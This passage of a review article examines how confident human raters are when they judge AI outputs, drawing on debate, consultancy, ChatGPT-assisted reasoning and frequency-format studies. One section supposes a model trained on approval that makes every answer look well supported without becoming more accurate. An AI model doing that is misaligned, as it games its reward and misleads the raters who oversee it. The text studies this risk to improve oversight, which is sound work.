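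Rahman and colleagues found overconfidence after both debate and consultancy, especially when confidence was above 80%. Harder questions cannot explain the increase in calibration error after consultancy, because the questions were the same and overall accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the truth but fell from 61% to 37% when the consultant argued for a falsehood, and these two effects largely cancelled out.

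Among judges with mainstream views who started and ended with the wrong verdict, confidence rose by 20.0% with a consultant and by 9.9% with a debate. Judges with mainstream views were also easier to talk out of a correct verdict. When they were right at first and the consultant argued for the opposite verdict, only 39.5% of their final verdicts were still right.

An AI system can have this effect without arguing at length. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* describes a larger experiment in which people answered ten questions and could see an AI model's answer before giving their final answer.

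The main sample in this 2025 paper was 1,161 people. One group saw only the AI's answer, and another also saw how confident the AI was.

| Group | % correct before | % correct after | Confidence before | Confidence after | Overconfidence before (points) | Overconfidence after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's answer | 63.0 | 69.0 | 66.7% | 77.7% | 3.7 | 8.7 |
| Saw the answer and the AI's confidence | 62.4 | 69.9 | 68.5% | 84.5% | 6.1 | 14.6 |

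The AI's answers helped, but people's confidence rose by more than their accuracy. The hard-easy effect would predict the opposite. Seeing the AI's confidence added almost 7 points to people's own confidence but less than 1 point to their accuracy. The researchers had excluded about 200 people based on their confidence answers, which somewhat affects the averages.

People may adopt some of the AI's confidence as their own. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) measured how close people's confidence in their own decisions came to that of an AI adviser. The adviser was almost perfectly calibrated, as it was 80.4% confident on average and right 80% of the time. But someone who is right only 65% of the time and adopts the AI's 80.4% confidence would be about 15 points overconfident.

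The most recent of the debate experiments also found that consultancy raised confidence without improving accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) analysed 507 people's verdicts on pairs of statements about little-known developments in science and technology. One pair concerned whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only paid for research into them. People chose a statement, rated their confidence, heard from one or two AI advisers and chose again.

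| | People | % correct before | % correct after | Confidence rating before | Confidence rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 57.4 | 73.4 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3 | 57.6 | 58.2 | 67.9 |

People's confidence rose by 16 points after consultancy, but their accuracy did not improve. After debate, their confidence rose by about 10 points and their accuracy by 16 points.

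There is strong evidence that confidence rose in both groups, but weaker evidence that debate leads to better verdicts than consultancy. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. With so few people, the final 9-point difference in accuracy could also be due to chance.

### Ratings that are not probabilities

It is tempting to subtract accuracy from the ratings in the last table and call the result overconfidence. However, Carro and colleagues' scale ran from 0 for "not at all confident" to 100 for "extremely confident". Someone who is guessing between two statements has a 50% chance of being right but might reasonably mark 0. The size of the overconfidence depends on how people understood the scale:

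| | Overconfidence if the rating is a percentage (points) | Overconfidence if 0 means a 50% chance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Before consultancy | 6 | 27 |
| After consultancy | 25 | 38 |
| Before debate | 17 | 38 |
| After debate | 10 | 26 |

Under both readings, overconfidence grew with consultancy and shrank with debate. But we can't tell from these ratings whether people were 10 or 26 points overconfident after a debate, so we can't calculate a proper calibration score.

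Rahman and colleagues did compute such scores, but their scale has the same problem. Their published rates imply that in about 85 of the 896 sessions, judges started with 40% confidence or less in the answer they had just chosen. Taken literally, these ratings mean the judges thought the other answer was more likely. But about 52% of these verdicts were right, so the judges probably meant that they were unsure. The Brier score penalises them as if they had been badly underconfident.

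This explains only part of the poor calibration, since it applies to about one session in ten. Judges whose initial confidence was 70% or more were right about 69% of the time, so they would have been slightly overconfident even if they had all said exactly 70%.

We learn even less from a yes-or-no question. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus in three waves of 21, 36 and 23 people. Participants worked on four mathematical problems themselves and could ask ChatGPT for help. On the hardest problem in the last wave, 93.8% thought the solution was correct and 80.0% said they could prove it, but only 47.8% of the submitted answers were right.

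The 80.0% figure is a share of people, not an average level of confidence, so the large gap doesn't by itself show overconfidence. Suppose ten people are each 60% sure of their answer and six of them are right. They are perfectly calibrated, but if someone asks whether they think their answer is correct, all ten will say yes. That produces a gap of 40 points between the share who say yes and the share who are right.

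The study has other weaknesses. Some questions were optional, so the percentages do not all come from the same people. That wave had at most 23 people, so 93.8% must be 15 out of 16, whereas the accuracy figure is 11 out of 23. The questions about correctness were meant for people who had used ChatGPT, but others seem to have answered them too. One table in the paper also lists accuracy on this problem as 13.0% instead of 47.8%.

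Hümmer and colleagues' results resemble a hard-easy effect. From the easiest problem to the hardest, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 47.8%, while the share of people who thought the solution was correct stayed between 88% and 100%. But the study had only one problem at each level of difficulty and no statistical tests, so the results are at most a reason to run a better experiment. Participants were also solving problems rather than rating outputs that someone else had requested.

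*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a clearer question. People work with an AI that has to select the piece they have in mind, and after a turn they rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that the AI selected the right one. A rating of 20 clearly means that the person thinks the AI is probably wrong. People separately rate how confident the AI sounds, so researchers can check whether someone has mistaken a confident tone for a correct choice.

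None of the experiments in this section involved reviewing code or rating the safety of an output. For the safety labels and checks of AI reasoning described at the beginning, raters recorded their doubts with flags, tick boxes or five-point scales, so those data cannot show whether the raters were overconfident.

### Difficult questions or persuasive advisers?

If we sort the main results by accuracy, they look much like the hard-easy effect:

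| Verdicts | People | Confidence scale | % correct | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, debate | 21 | 5% to 95% | 88 | Underconfident |
| Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, human debate | 19 in all conditions | 0% to 100% | 84 | Overconfident from 90%, underconfident below |
| Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, human consultancy | 19 in all conditions | 0% to 100% | 74 | Overconfident |
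| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 68 in both conditions | 0 to 100 | 70 | Overconfident, mostly above 80 |
| *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, AI's answer shown | About 390 | Percent | 69 | Overconfident by 9 points |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 68 in both conditions | 0 to 100 | 60 | Overconfident, with a much worse Brier score |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 92 | Rating from 0 to 100 | 58 | Overconfident by 10 or 26 points |
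| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 80 | Rating from 0 to 100 | 49 | Overconfident by 25 or 38 points |

A general bias towards overconfidence would not explain the first two rows. Difficulty fits the order of the rows quite well, and limits of the scale probably contribute at both ends. But people became more overconfident about the same questions after hearing from one adviser, even though their accuracy stayed level or improved. Difficulty cannot explain that change, and persuasion explains it better.

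How researchers chose the questions probably also matters. None of the debate experiments drew outputs at random from an AI system's normal work. The two on science fiction stories used questions that most hurried readers had got wrong. Rahman and colleagues selected claims whose false versions sounded plausible, and Carro and colleagues wrote their false statements to be convincing. If overconfidence comes from selected samples, people should have been overconfident on such questions even before any adviser spoke.

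Carro and colleagues' results show how this can happen. Before the experiment, they asked people a general question about each topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. They had written the experiment's specific questions so that a wrong general belief would usually lead to a wrong answer.

| General belief of judges in the debate condition | % correct before | Confidence rating before | % correct after | Confidence rating after |
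|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (47 people) | 61.7 | 55.3 | 70.2 | 66.2 |
| Wrong (45 people) | 20.0 | 61.2 | 44.4 | 69.6 |

People with the wrong belief were far less accurate but, if anything, slightly more confident. They seem to have trusted their general belief as much as the others trusted theirs, and it misled them on most of these questions. A developer could not have used confidence to tell the two groups apart.

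Consultants who are wrong half the time are also much less reliable than a good AI system. If Rahman and colleagues' judges had reacted the same way to a consultant who was right 90% of the time, about 79% of their verdicts would have been right instead of 60%. If their confidence had stayed the same, most or all of their average overconfidence might have disappeared. But they would still have been right on only 37% of the claims the consultant got wrong, and developers employ raters to catch those errors.

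Even so, confidence after a debate is somewhat informative. Across Carro and colleagues' debate and deliberation experiments, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75.0% of those with a confidence rating of 85 or more. The researchers also formed 72 groups of three judges who had seen the same debate. A simple majority vote was right in 45 groups and a confidence-weighted vote in 47. The weighted vote had the same two-group lead before the debate, so this is very weak evidence that weighting helps.

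The accuracy of high-confidence verdicts varies widely between experiments. Khan and colleagues' trained judges were right on 94% of the verdicts they gave at least 75% confidence. In Michael, Mahdi and colleagues' human debates, judges were right on 88% of verdicts given at least 95%, and in Carro and colleagues' experiments, 75% of ratings of at least 85 were correct. A developer who accepted the most confident verdicts without a second review could therefore expect between about one error in 17 and one in four, depending on the raters, the questions and the scale.

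## Are people more accurate about a whole batch than about single outputs?

On tricky quiz questions, people's estimates of how many they had got right were more accurate than their confidence in single answers. If the same is true of people who check AI outputs, a developer could correct for overconfidence in single verdicts by asking each rater how many they got right. The debate and consultancy experiments do not settle this, because the researchers compared confidence with accuracy one verdict at a time. The closest evidence comes from two other experiments. People who solved problems with an AI assistant greatly overestimated their total score in one, and people who had practised with an assistant underestimated theirs in the other.

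### Counts that were too high

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic problems from the law school admission test. Their paper, *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, later appeared in a journal as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. ChatGPT was open next to each problem, and participants had to send it at least one message before answering. After each answer, they rated their confidence on a slider from "unsure" (0) to "certain" (100). At the end, they estimated how many of the 20 problems they had solved correctly with the AI.

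These people were solving problems rather than rating outputs, but the two tasks were often similar. About 59% described relying heavily on ChatGPT, typically by pasting in the problem and taking its answer. Someone who does this accepts every output, so their estimate of their own score is effectively an estimate of how many outputs were right. According to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news article from the Finnish research institute HIIT, most participants rarely sent more than one message per problem. The average was 2.4, so a minority must have sent many.

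On average, participants solved 13.0 problems and thought they had solved 16.5. Nobody solved more than 16. ChatGPT working alone averaged 13.7.

In a second study, one group worked with ChatGPT and another without it. The researchers promised everyone a small bonus for an estimate close to their actual score.

| Group | People | % correct | Mean item confidence | Count, as % | Error of the count, per 20 |
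|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 246 | 65 | 81 | 83 | +3.5 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 245 | 67 | 85 | 86 | +3.8 |
| Study 2, without ChatGPT | 207 | 49 | 75 | 68 | +3.9 |

The figures for mean item confidence are estimates. Fernandes and colleagues reported average confidence separately for right and wrong answers, so each figure in the table is an average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of answer was.

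With ChatGPT, the confidence-frequency effect disappeared. People's counts were as high as their confidence in single answers, and both were 16 to 19 points above their accuracy. Without ChatGPT, the count was about 7 points lower than item confidence, as in the quiz experiments, but still almost 20 points too high. These comparisons are a little uncertain because people may have used 0 on the slider to mean a pure guess among five options, which has a 20% chance of being right. If so, their item confidence was 3 to 5 points higher than the table shows, but the count would still be within about 2 points of it in both ChatGPT groups.

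The bonus did not help. Participants with ChatGPT overestimated their score by slightly more in the second study than in the first.

#### Was ChatGPT to blame?

In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, Koch (2026) describes a widening gap between people's actual and estimated performance when they use AI. Koch suggests that people judge themselves by the quality of the finished output, which AI improves faster than it improves their understanding.

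In the first study, Fernandes and colleagues compared their participants with 3,543 people who had solved the same problems without AI in earlier research, and estimated that the tendency to overestimate was about twice as strong with ChatGPT. But in the second study, people who worked without AI overestimated their scores just as much as those who had ChatGPT, so access to AI does not by itself explain the overestimates. The second study's comparison is imperfect because the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people recruited for the group without ChatGPT and only 5 of the 250 in the other group, mostly for finishing too quickly.

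The two groups may have gone wrong for different reasons. Before seeing any problems, participants in the first study expected to solve 16.0 with ChatGPT and thought ChatGPT would solve 16.5 by itself. After the test, they raised the second estimate to 17.7. Their confidence in single answers added up to about 16 correct. So every figure they could have based a count on was too high by a similar amount, and taking the test did not correct this.

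In Moore and Healy's account, people combine what they expected with an imperfect impression of how they did. Averaging an expectation of 16.0 with an unbiased impression of 13.0 would give an estimate between the two. People's estimates were above both, so the account can explain them only if the impression was also inflated.

The impression probably came from item confidence. Among people with ChatGPT, the count correlated with average item confidence at 0.46 in the first study and 0.62 in the second, but with the actual score at only 0.32 and 0.34. Most of Fleisig and Zakay's students also based their totals on item confidence, but their totals were too low because they forgot many answers they were only fairly sure of. People who have just read ChatGPT's reasoning may feel nearly certain of most answers, and so have few less certain ones to forget.

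People who rated their own technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more, with weak correlations of 0.21 and 0.20. These results give developers no reason to expect raters who are familiar with the technology to estimate their scores more accurately.

#### What item confidence still adds

The results with ChatGPT do not replicate Treadwell and Nelson's finding that item confidence predicts performance better than judgments about whole sets. Average item confidence correlated with the actual score at 0.27 in the first study and 0.28 in the second, slightly lower than for the count, though the differences could easily be due to chance. Neither measure would rank raters well, since even a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in scores.

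But item confidence can show to some extent which verdicts need a second look, which a single count cannot do. Fernandes and colleagues measured how often a person's confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one when one of each was picked at random. Chance would be 50%, and the average was 62% with ChatGPT and 61% without it. In the first study, 36 of the 246 participants did no better than chance.

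### Predictions that were too low

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite error among 704 people in the United Kingdom. Participants practised ten fraction arithmetic problems and saw the correct solution after each. Four of the five groups could ask an AI assistant for hints or complete answers during practice. Everyone then predicted how many of six new problems they would solve and took the test without AI.

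They solved about 3.8 problems on average. Their predictions were too low in all five groups, by 0.53 to 0.93 problems, or 9 to 16 percentage points.

The group that never had an AI assistant got 68% of the practice problems right and 65% of the test problems. If they had expected to do as well on the test as in practice, their average prediction would have been about 4.1 correct answers, very close to their actual average of 3.9. They had just seen the correct answers to the practice problems and knew how well they had done, but they still expected to do worse on the test.

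For the other groups, practice scores were a less reliable guide to test scores. People who used the assistant without special feedback or rewards got 77% right in practice but 62% in the test. They correctly expected to score lower without the AI, but they overestimated the drop.

During practice, some participants received written feedback about how they had used the assistant and how much of the work they had done themselves. The feedback reduced how often they asked for complete answers and improved their test scores, but had no detectable effect on the accuracy of their predictions. This is unsurprising, because Maier and colleagues deliberately left out whether the answers were right. A rater who gets feedback only on their working methods would likewise not learn from it whether their judgments were right.

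These estimates are not quite the same as the counts in the other experiments, because people made them before seeing the test. They rated their confidence after each test answer, but nobody asked them to estimate their total again at the end.

### Why the errors went in opposite directions

| | Logic problems | Fractions |
|---|---|---|
| Type of answer | Choice of five options | Worked out by the participant |
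| AI during the test | Yes in two groups, no in one | No |
| When people estimated their score | After the test | Before the test |
| Correct answers shown beforehand | None reported | After each practice problem |
| Error of the estimate | 18 to 20 points too high | 9 to 16 points too low |

AI use probably does not explain the difference. Many people had ChatGPT when solving the logic problems, but those who worked without it also overestimated their scores. Nobody had an assistant during the fractions test, and people who had practised without AI also underestimated their scores.

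Difficulty explains only part of the difference. The logic problems were hard for people without ChatGPT, who got about half of them right, so we might expect them to overestimate how many they got right. But people with ChatGPT got 67% right, slightly more than people got on the fractions, and overestimated just as much.

Feedback is not a good explanation either. In Rouault, Dayan and Fleming's *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, people gave lower estimates when they got no feedback, so if feedback were the explanation, the estimates for the logic problems should have been the lower ones.

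The type of problem may matter more. The wrong options in an admission test are meant to be plausible, so people can choose one without noticing the mistake. People who add fractions themselves usually notice when they get stuck. They also rated the mental effort of practice above 7 on a nine-point scale in every group, and this effort may have made them pessimistic. Reading a finished answer from ChatGPT takes much less effort.

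If this is right, rating AI outputs is more like solving the logic problems, because the rater usually sees a finished and plausible answer. Raters with little experience of their own mistakes would tend to overestimate how many verdicts they got right. The two experiments differ in too many ways to prove this. A better test would ask the same raters for their confidence in each verdict, a forecast and a count, all on the same outputs.

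Until someone does that, applying a standard correction to raters' counts would be risky. An instruction that raises people's totals, like the one in Liberman's experiment, could have helped the Konstanz students with the city questions, but it would have made the ChatGPT users' estimates worse.

### How the choice of outputs moves both judgments

A rater can seem to know their own accuracy very well in one batch and very poorly in the next, even if they never change how they judge. Suppose a rater relies on one clue when checking a chatbot's answers, such as whether the sources look appropriate. In 1,000 ordinary outputs, the clue leads to the right verdict on 900. The rater has learned this and is 90% confident in each verdict.

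The developer now uses an automatic filter to pick out suspicious outputs. It flags 80 of the 100 outputs on which the clue is misleading, and 120 of the other 900. The clue leads to the right verdict on 120 of the 200 outputs in this queue, or 60%, and on 780 of the 800 unflagged outputs, or 97.5%.

Suppose the rater has worked on such queues for a long time and has learned from later corrections that about 30 of every 50 verdicts are right. The rater still reports 90% confidence in each verdict, because the clue looks the same in every output. When asked how many of the 50 verdicts are right, the rater guesses 30, based on earlier queues.

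| Batch of 50 outputs | Correct verdicts, on average | Overconfidence (points) | Count | Error of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from the flagged queue | 30 | +30 | 30 | 0 |
| Half from the queue, half random | 37.5 | +15 | 30 | −7.5 |
| Random sample of all outputs | 45 | 0 | 30 | −15 |
| Only outputs that the filter did not flag | 48.75 | −7.5 | 30 | −18.75 |

The rater gave the same answers for the flagged queue and the random sample. In the flagged queue, the rater's count of correct verdicts is exactly right, but their confidence in individual items is much too high. That same confidence is exactly right for the random sample, but the count is 15 too low. Chance cannot explain an error that large, because the number of correct verdicts in a random batch of 50 would typically vary by only about 2.

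In the mixed batch, item confidence implies 45 correct verdicts and the count is 30. Their average, 37.5, happens to be right. But the simple average would be wrong for any other mixture, and a developer who knows that exactly half the outputs in a batch are flagged also knows how to find a better estimate.

The two judgments can also agree and both be wrong. A rater who has only worked on ordinary outputs and has just started on the flagged queue might be 90% confident in each verdict and expect 45 of the 50 to be right, when only 30 are. The agreement shows only that the rater drew on the same kind of experience for both answers. The people who solved logic problems with ChatGPT also gave two matching estimates that were both much too high.

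This example uses large numbers to make the effect easy to see. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the majority vote was about 9 percentage points less accurate on the sentences that the AI rater was unsure about than on all sentences, or about 5 fewer correct verdicts in 50. If single raters' accuracy fell by as much as the majority's, someone who used the number of correct verdicts in one kind of batch as an estimate for the other would be wrong by about 5 in 50.

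### When the outputs themselves change

#### A new model

Replacing the model can make raters' experience out of date, even if the developer draws every batch at random. Suppose the old model usually gave no source when it made things up, and raters learned that its answers with sources were right 90% of the time. The new model gives sources for almost everything, including its mistakes, and its answers with sources are right only 70% of the time.

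A rater who accepts 50 such answers will be 90% confident in each and guess that about 45 verdicts were right, when the true number is about 35. In the flagged queue, the experienced rater's count was accurate because the rater knew how earlier queues had turned out. Nobody has that experience with a new model, so both the confidence in each verdict and the estimated count are too high.

Both judgments will instead be too low if the new model is more reliable and its answers with sources are right 98% of the time. A developer cannot tell whether the judgments are too high or too low by comparing item confidence with the count, because the two match in either case.

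#### Rare failures

When faults are very rare, a rater can get their number almost right and still miss most of them. Suppose 5 outputs in a set of 500 are dangerous. The rater marks 6 as dangerous, but only 1 of those is. The rater marks the other 494 as safe, including the 4 remaining dangerous outputs.

The rater was right on 491 of the 500 outputs, or 98.2%. An estimate of 490 would be excellent, but so would an estimate of 495 from someone who marked every output as safe without reading it.

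The rater's average confidence per item also obscures the problem. If the rater was 90% confident in each of the 6 "dangerous" verdicts and only 1 was right, the rater was overconfident by about 73 percentage points on those verdicts. But they make up such a small part of the set that they add less than 1 point to the rater's average overconfidence. It is therefore more useful to examine the two kinds of verdict separately and count how many of the dangerous outputs the rater caught.

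Raters learn little about such failures from experience. If 1 output in 100 is dangerous, about 60% of random batches of 50 contain no dangerous outputs. A rater could complete several batches, receive accurate feedback after each one, and still have no idea how often they would miss a dangerous output.

#### Outputs trained to win approval

Training on human approval can weaken the clues raters use. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right. At first, 600 look well supported, and 540 of these are right. The other 400 look poorly supported, and 160 are right. A rater accepts the first group with 90% confidence and rejects the second with 60% confidence. This rater is perfectly calibrated and gets 780 verdicts right.

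Now suppose that training teaches the model to make every answer look well supported but does not make it any more accurate. This is an extreme case, but it shows what can happen:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 70% | 70% |
| Answers the rater accepts | 60% | 100% |
| Verdicts that are right | 78% | 70% |
| Mean item confidence | 78% | 90% |
| Count for 50 verdicts, based on earlier experience | 39 | 39 |
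| Correct verdicts out of 50, on average | 39 | 35 |

The developer would see approval rise from 60% to 100%, although the answers were no better. The rater's estimate of how many verdicts were correct would be 8 points too high, compared with 20 points for their average confidence in single verdicts. But the confidence ratings would no longer help identify mistakes, because the rater would be 90% confident in every verdict.

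Some evidence suggests that appearance can have this kind of effect. Koch describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI system's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiment did not test whether training for approval produces the same result.

### Raters who know that the model is usually right

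If raters misjudge a batch because their experience misleads them, a developer could tell them how accurate the model is. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) came close to this by telling people that an AI model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The model answered 75% of the questions correctly.

In the first of the two studies, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone and gave the probability that they were right. Half of them then read the model's arguments for both options. Finally, everyone questioned the model and answered again.

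Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but anyone who had accepted all of the model's original answers would have got 75%. When the model's original answer was wrong, people were right 72 times out of 192, or 38%. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had supported the correct answer during the conversation, so the person did not have to discover the mistake. In another 40, people noticed contradictions or combined what they had learned from several questions.

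Reading arguments for both sides did not reliably improve overall accuracy, but it did help on questions the model got wrong. People who had not read the arguments had better Brier scores. Recchia and colleagues explain that these people trusted the model's answers more, which improved their scores because the model was usually right. The researchers warn that this advantage may not appear in other circumstances.

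Good calibration can come from trusting a model that happens to be reliable on the chosen questions, without any ability to spot its mistakes. For example, someone who accepts every answer and always reports 75% confidence has a Brier score of 0.188 if the model is right 75% of the time. If the same person works on a flagged queue where the model is right only 60% of the time, the score rises to 0.263, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%.

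Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. People who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. Some may have succeeded by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That approach becomes less useful as models surpass the knowledge of the people checking them.

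The second study gave people much more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to judge 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw the AI's answer and reasoning, and half also received a checklist written by the same AI model. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with the checklist and 74% without it. The AI's answers were again right 75% of the time, so up to 16 hours of research per person produced no better results than accepting every answer.

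The research made people more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. A freelancer who accepted every answer and estimated that 36 of the 48 were right would have given a perfect count without knowing which 12 were wrong.

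## Does wording a question as a frequency help by itself?

A developer who wants better confidence figures might start by changing a few words on the rating form. Instead of "What is the probability that your verdict is correct?", it could say "Of 100 outputs like this, how many would you judge correctly?" Psychologists have reported large benefits from frequency formats, but the term covers three different changes:

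| What changes | Example | What the rater has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The information | "The checker flagged 8 of the 10 faulty outputs and 50 of the 990 sound ones." | Calculate with the figures |
| The question about one verdict | "Of 100 outputs like this, how many would you judge correctly?" | Think of similar outputs |
| The question about a finished series | "How many of your last 50 verdicts were right?" | Make a count judgment |

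The most impressive results come from experiments that changed the information. They are poor evidence for changing either of the questions.

### Giving people information as counts

Suppose an automatic checker screens 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are faulty. It flags 8 of the faulty outputs and 50 of the sound ones. Of the 58 flagged outputs, 8 are faulty, so a flagged output that reaches a rater has about a 14% chance of being faulty (8 ÷ 58).

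The developer could give the same facts as percentages: 1% of outputs are faulty, and the checker flags 80% of faulty outputs and 5.05% of sound ones. The rater would then need Bayes' rule:

(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.0505) = 0.14

Most people find this hard. In 1982 David Eddy reported that 95 out of 100 physicians given a similar problem put a woman's chance of having breast cancer after a positive screening test at between 70% and 80%, when it was under 8%. The test detected 80% of cancers, and many of the physicians probably mistook that figure for the answer.

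Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995) that people handle counts better because they learn from experience one case at a time. A doctor without books or statistics only has to remember how many patients with a symptom had the disease and how many did not. In our example, an experienced rater would only have to remember the 8 and the 50, which already reflect how rare faults are. But the rater would first have to find out which flags were right.

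To test the idea, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students at the University of Salzburg 15 problems of this kind. Each student solved every problem twice, a week apart, once with percentages and once with counts. Some versions contained three figures, as above. Shorter versions gave only the two needed for the final division. In our example, those would be the 58 of 1,000 outputs that the checker flags and the 8 of 1,000 that are both flagged and faulty. The researchers accepted an answer only if the figure was right and the written working showed a correct method.

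Other researchers have since made the same comparison with medical students (*Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, 2015), managers (*Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, 2015), and clinicians (*Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, 2023).

| Participants | % correct with percentages | % correct with counts |
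|---|---|---|
| Salzburg students, three figures | 16 | 46 |
| Salzburg students, two figures | 28 | 50 |
| Medical students | 7 | 45 |
| Managers | 20 | 39 |
| Clinicians | 9 | 21 |

Counts helped every group, but at least half of the answers were still wrong. Weber, Binder and Krauss put the success rate at only 24% in the title of their article in *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2019, edited by Mandel, Navarrete and colleagues). Among clinicians, 36% of those who received counts gave the share of sick people who test positive, which was not reliably lower than the 41% of those who received percentages. Eddy's physicians seem to have made the same mistake.

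#### Why counts help

Part of the benefit comes from easier arithmetic, since the Salzburg students also did better with percentages when they had only one division left to do.

In a second experiment, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage changed the wording of problems without changing the calculation. Fifteen students in Konstanz read either that the probability of a disease was 1% or that 1% of people had it. They used Bayes' rule in 66 of 540 answers with probabilities and in 60 of 540 with frequencies given as percentages. As the researchers had predicted, frequency wording without actual counts did not help.

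The first experiment also changed both the format of the information and the wording of the question. Students who got counts had to say how many women in a new group they expected to have cancer, while students who got percentages had to give the probability for one woman. According to *Previous beliefs affect Bayesian reasoning in conditions fostering gist comprehension* (2023), people who receive counts are much less accurate if they then have to give a probability for a single case. But the question may not need frequency wording, because the same paper describes work by Tubau and colleagues in which most people gave correct single-case probabilities, as long as the question was about a group that the text had already described.

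In our example, "How likely is the checker to flag a faulty output?" matches the statement that it flagged 8 of 10 faulty outputs. "How likely is a flagged output to be faulty?" is harder because the rater has to form a new group, the 58 flagged outputs. So the difficulty may come more from the regrouping than from the word "likely". *Frequency formats are a small part of the base rate story* (2007) argued that drawing people's attention to groups is neither sufficient nor necessary for them to use base rates better.

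#### Counts that mislead

Counts are only this easy to use if faulty and sound outputs appear in their natural proportions. Suppose the developer tests the checker on 100 faulty outputs and 100 sound ones, to be sure of having enough faults. It flags 80 of the faulty outputs and 5 of the sound ones. A rater who sees these counts might conclude that 94% of flags (80 of 85) are right, although only 14% are right in normal use. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's definition of a frequency format excluded samples like this.

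Stating a risk as a count can also change how serious it seems. *Maximizers' Susceptibility to the Effect of Frequency vs. Percentage Format* (2022) describes an experiment by Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor with forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who thought a patient was more likely to commit violence when they read the risk as "10 out of 100" than when they read it as "10%". Raters might likewise become more suspicious, without becoming more accurate, if a form gives the fault rate as 10 out of 100 outputs rather than 10%.

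If a form must explain how far to trust a checker, the developer can do the division and write "About 1 in 7 flagged outputs is faulty". Adding that the figure comes from 58 flags would show how rough it is, since its standard error is between 4 and 5 percentage points. With 5,800 flags, the standard error would be less than half a point.

### Why this does not carry over to confidence

Cosmides and Tooby (1996), in *Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all?*, got even better results with counts. On a well-known problem in which people usually neglect the base rate, 76% of their participants answered correctly, and 92% did in the best condition. Cosmides and Tooby added this to growing evidence that frequency formats remove several errors, including overconfidence. Gigerenzer had grouped these errors in much the same way in 1991.

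However, the evidence on overconfidence came from students who estimated how many of their own quiz answers were right, with no figures to calculate from. Knowing how often your own verdicts are wrong, which people can learn from regular feedback, is a separate skill from using Bayes' rule to work out 8 ÷ 58, so a benefit for one task is no reason to expect a benefit for the other. People also estimated far too few correct answers on the city questions in Konstanz and far too many on logic problems solved with ChatGPT.

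Accurate counts over a long series also don't justify rewording the question about a single verdict. In Konstanz, counts moved closer to confidence in individual items as the series got shorter. If a form asks about one output but mentions 100, the rater may just picture that output 100 times.

### Asking about one verdict in frequency words

*Effects of a relative-frequency elicitation question on likelihood judgment accuracy* (Price, 1998) tested nearly the same change that our developer has in mind. In three experiments, college students answered 40 two-option general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence in each answer in one of two ways. They either answered "What is the probability that you chose the correct answer?" or imagined 100 questions "for which you felt this certain" and said how many they would get right.

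The frequency question led to lower figures, fewer claims of complete certainty and less scatter. Less scatter helps whatever a rater's average confidence is. If a rater should say 75% but says 65% or 85% at random, the errors add 0.01 to the expected Brier score. Random errors of 5 points would add only 0.0025.

Lowering people's stated confidence improves calibration only when they are overconfident. Suppose the frequency question lowered everyone's confidence by 5 points. In the first Konstanz experiment, this would have reduced overconfidence on the selected questions from about 14 points to 9. On the random city questions, where students were well calibrated, it would have made them about 6 points underconfident. A developer with audit items could get the same result by subtracting 5 points from the answers to the ordinary question.

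Price considered two explanations. The frequency question may reduce random error in how people report their confidence, or it may lead them to use what they know about frequencies and judge more simply.

A reduction in random error could explain why claims of certainty are rarer, because someone who feels 90% sure but errs by 10 points in either direction will say 100% half the time. It explains lower averages less well, because the effects of error at the two ends of the scale partly cancel out. With errors of 10 points and roughly the mix of guesses and certain answers that the Konstanz students gave, removing the error would lower average confidence by less than 1 point. If the frequency question lowers confidence by much more than that, people are probably thinking about something different when they answer it.

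#### Outputs like what?

Price's question specified cases in which the student felt equally certain. "Outputs like this" is much vaguer. Cosmides and Tooby illustrated the problem with an example adapted from the mathematician Richard von Mises. Mrs. X is 49 and healthy, and her mother had breast cancer. Suppose that in a given year breast cancer develops in 4% of women aged 35 to 50, 11% of women aged 45 to 90, and 22% of women aged 45 to 90 whose mothers had it. Mrs. X belongs to all three groups, so the question of how many women "like her" get breast cancer has no single answer.

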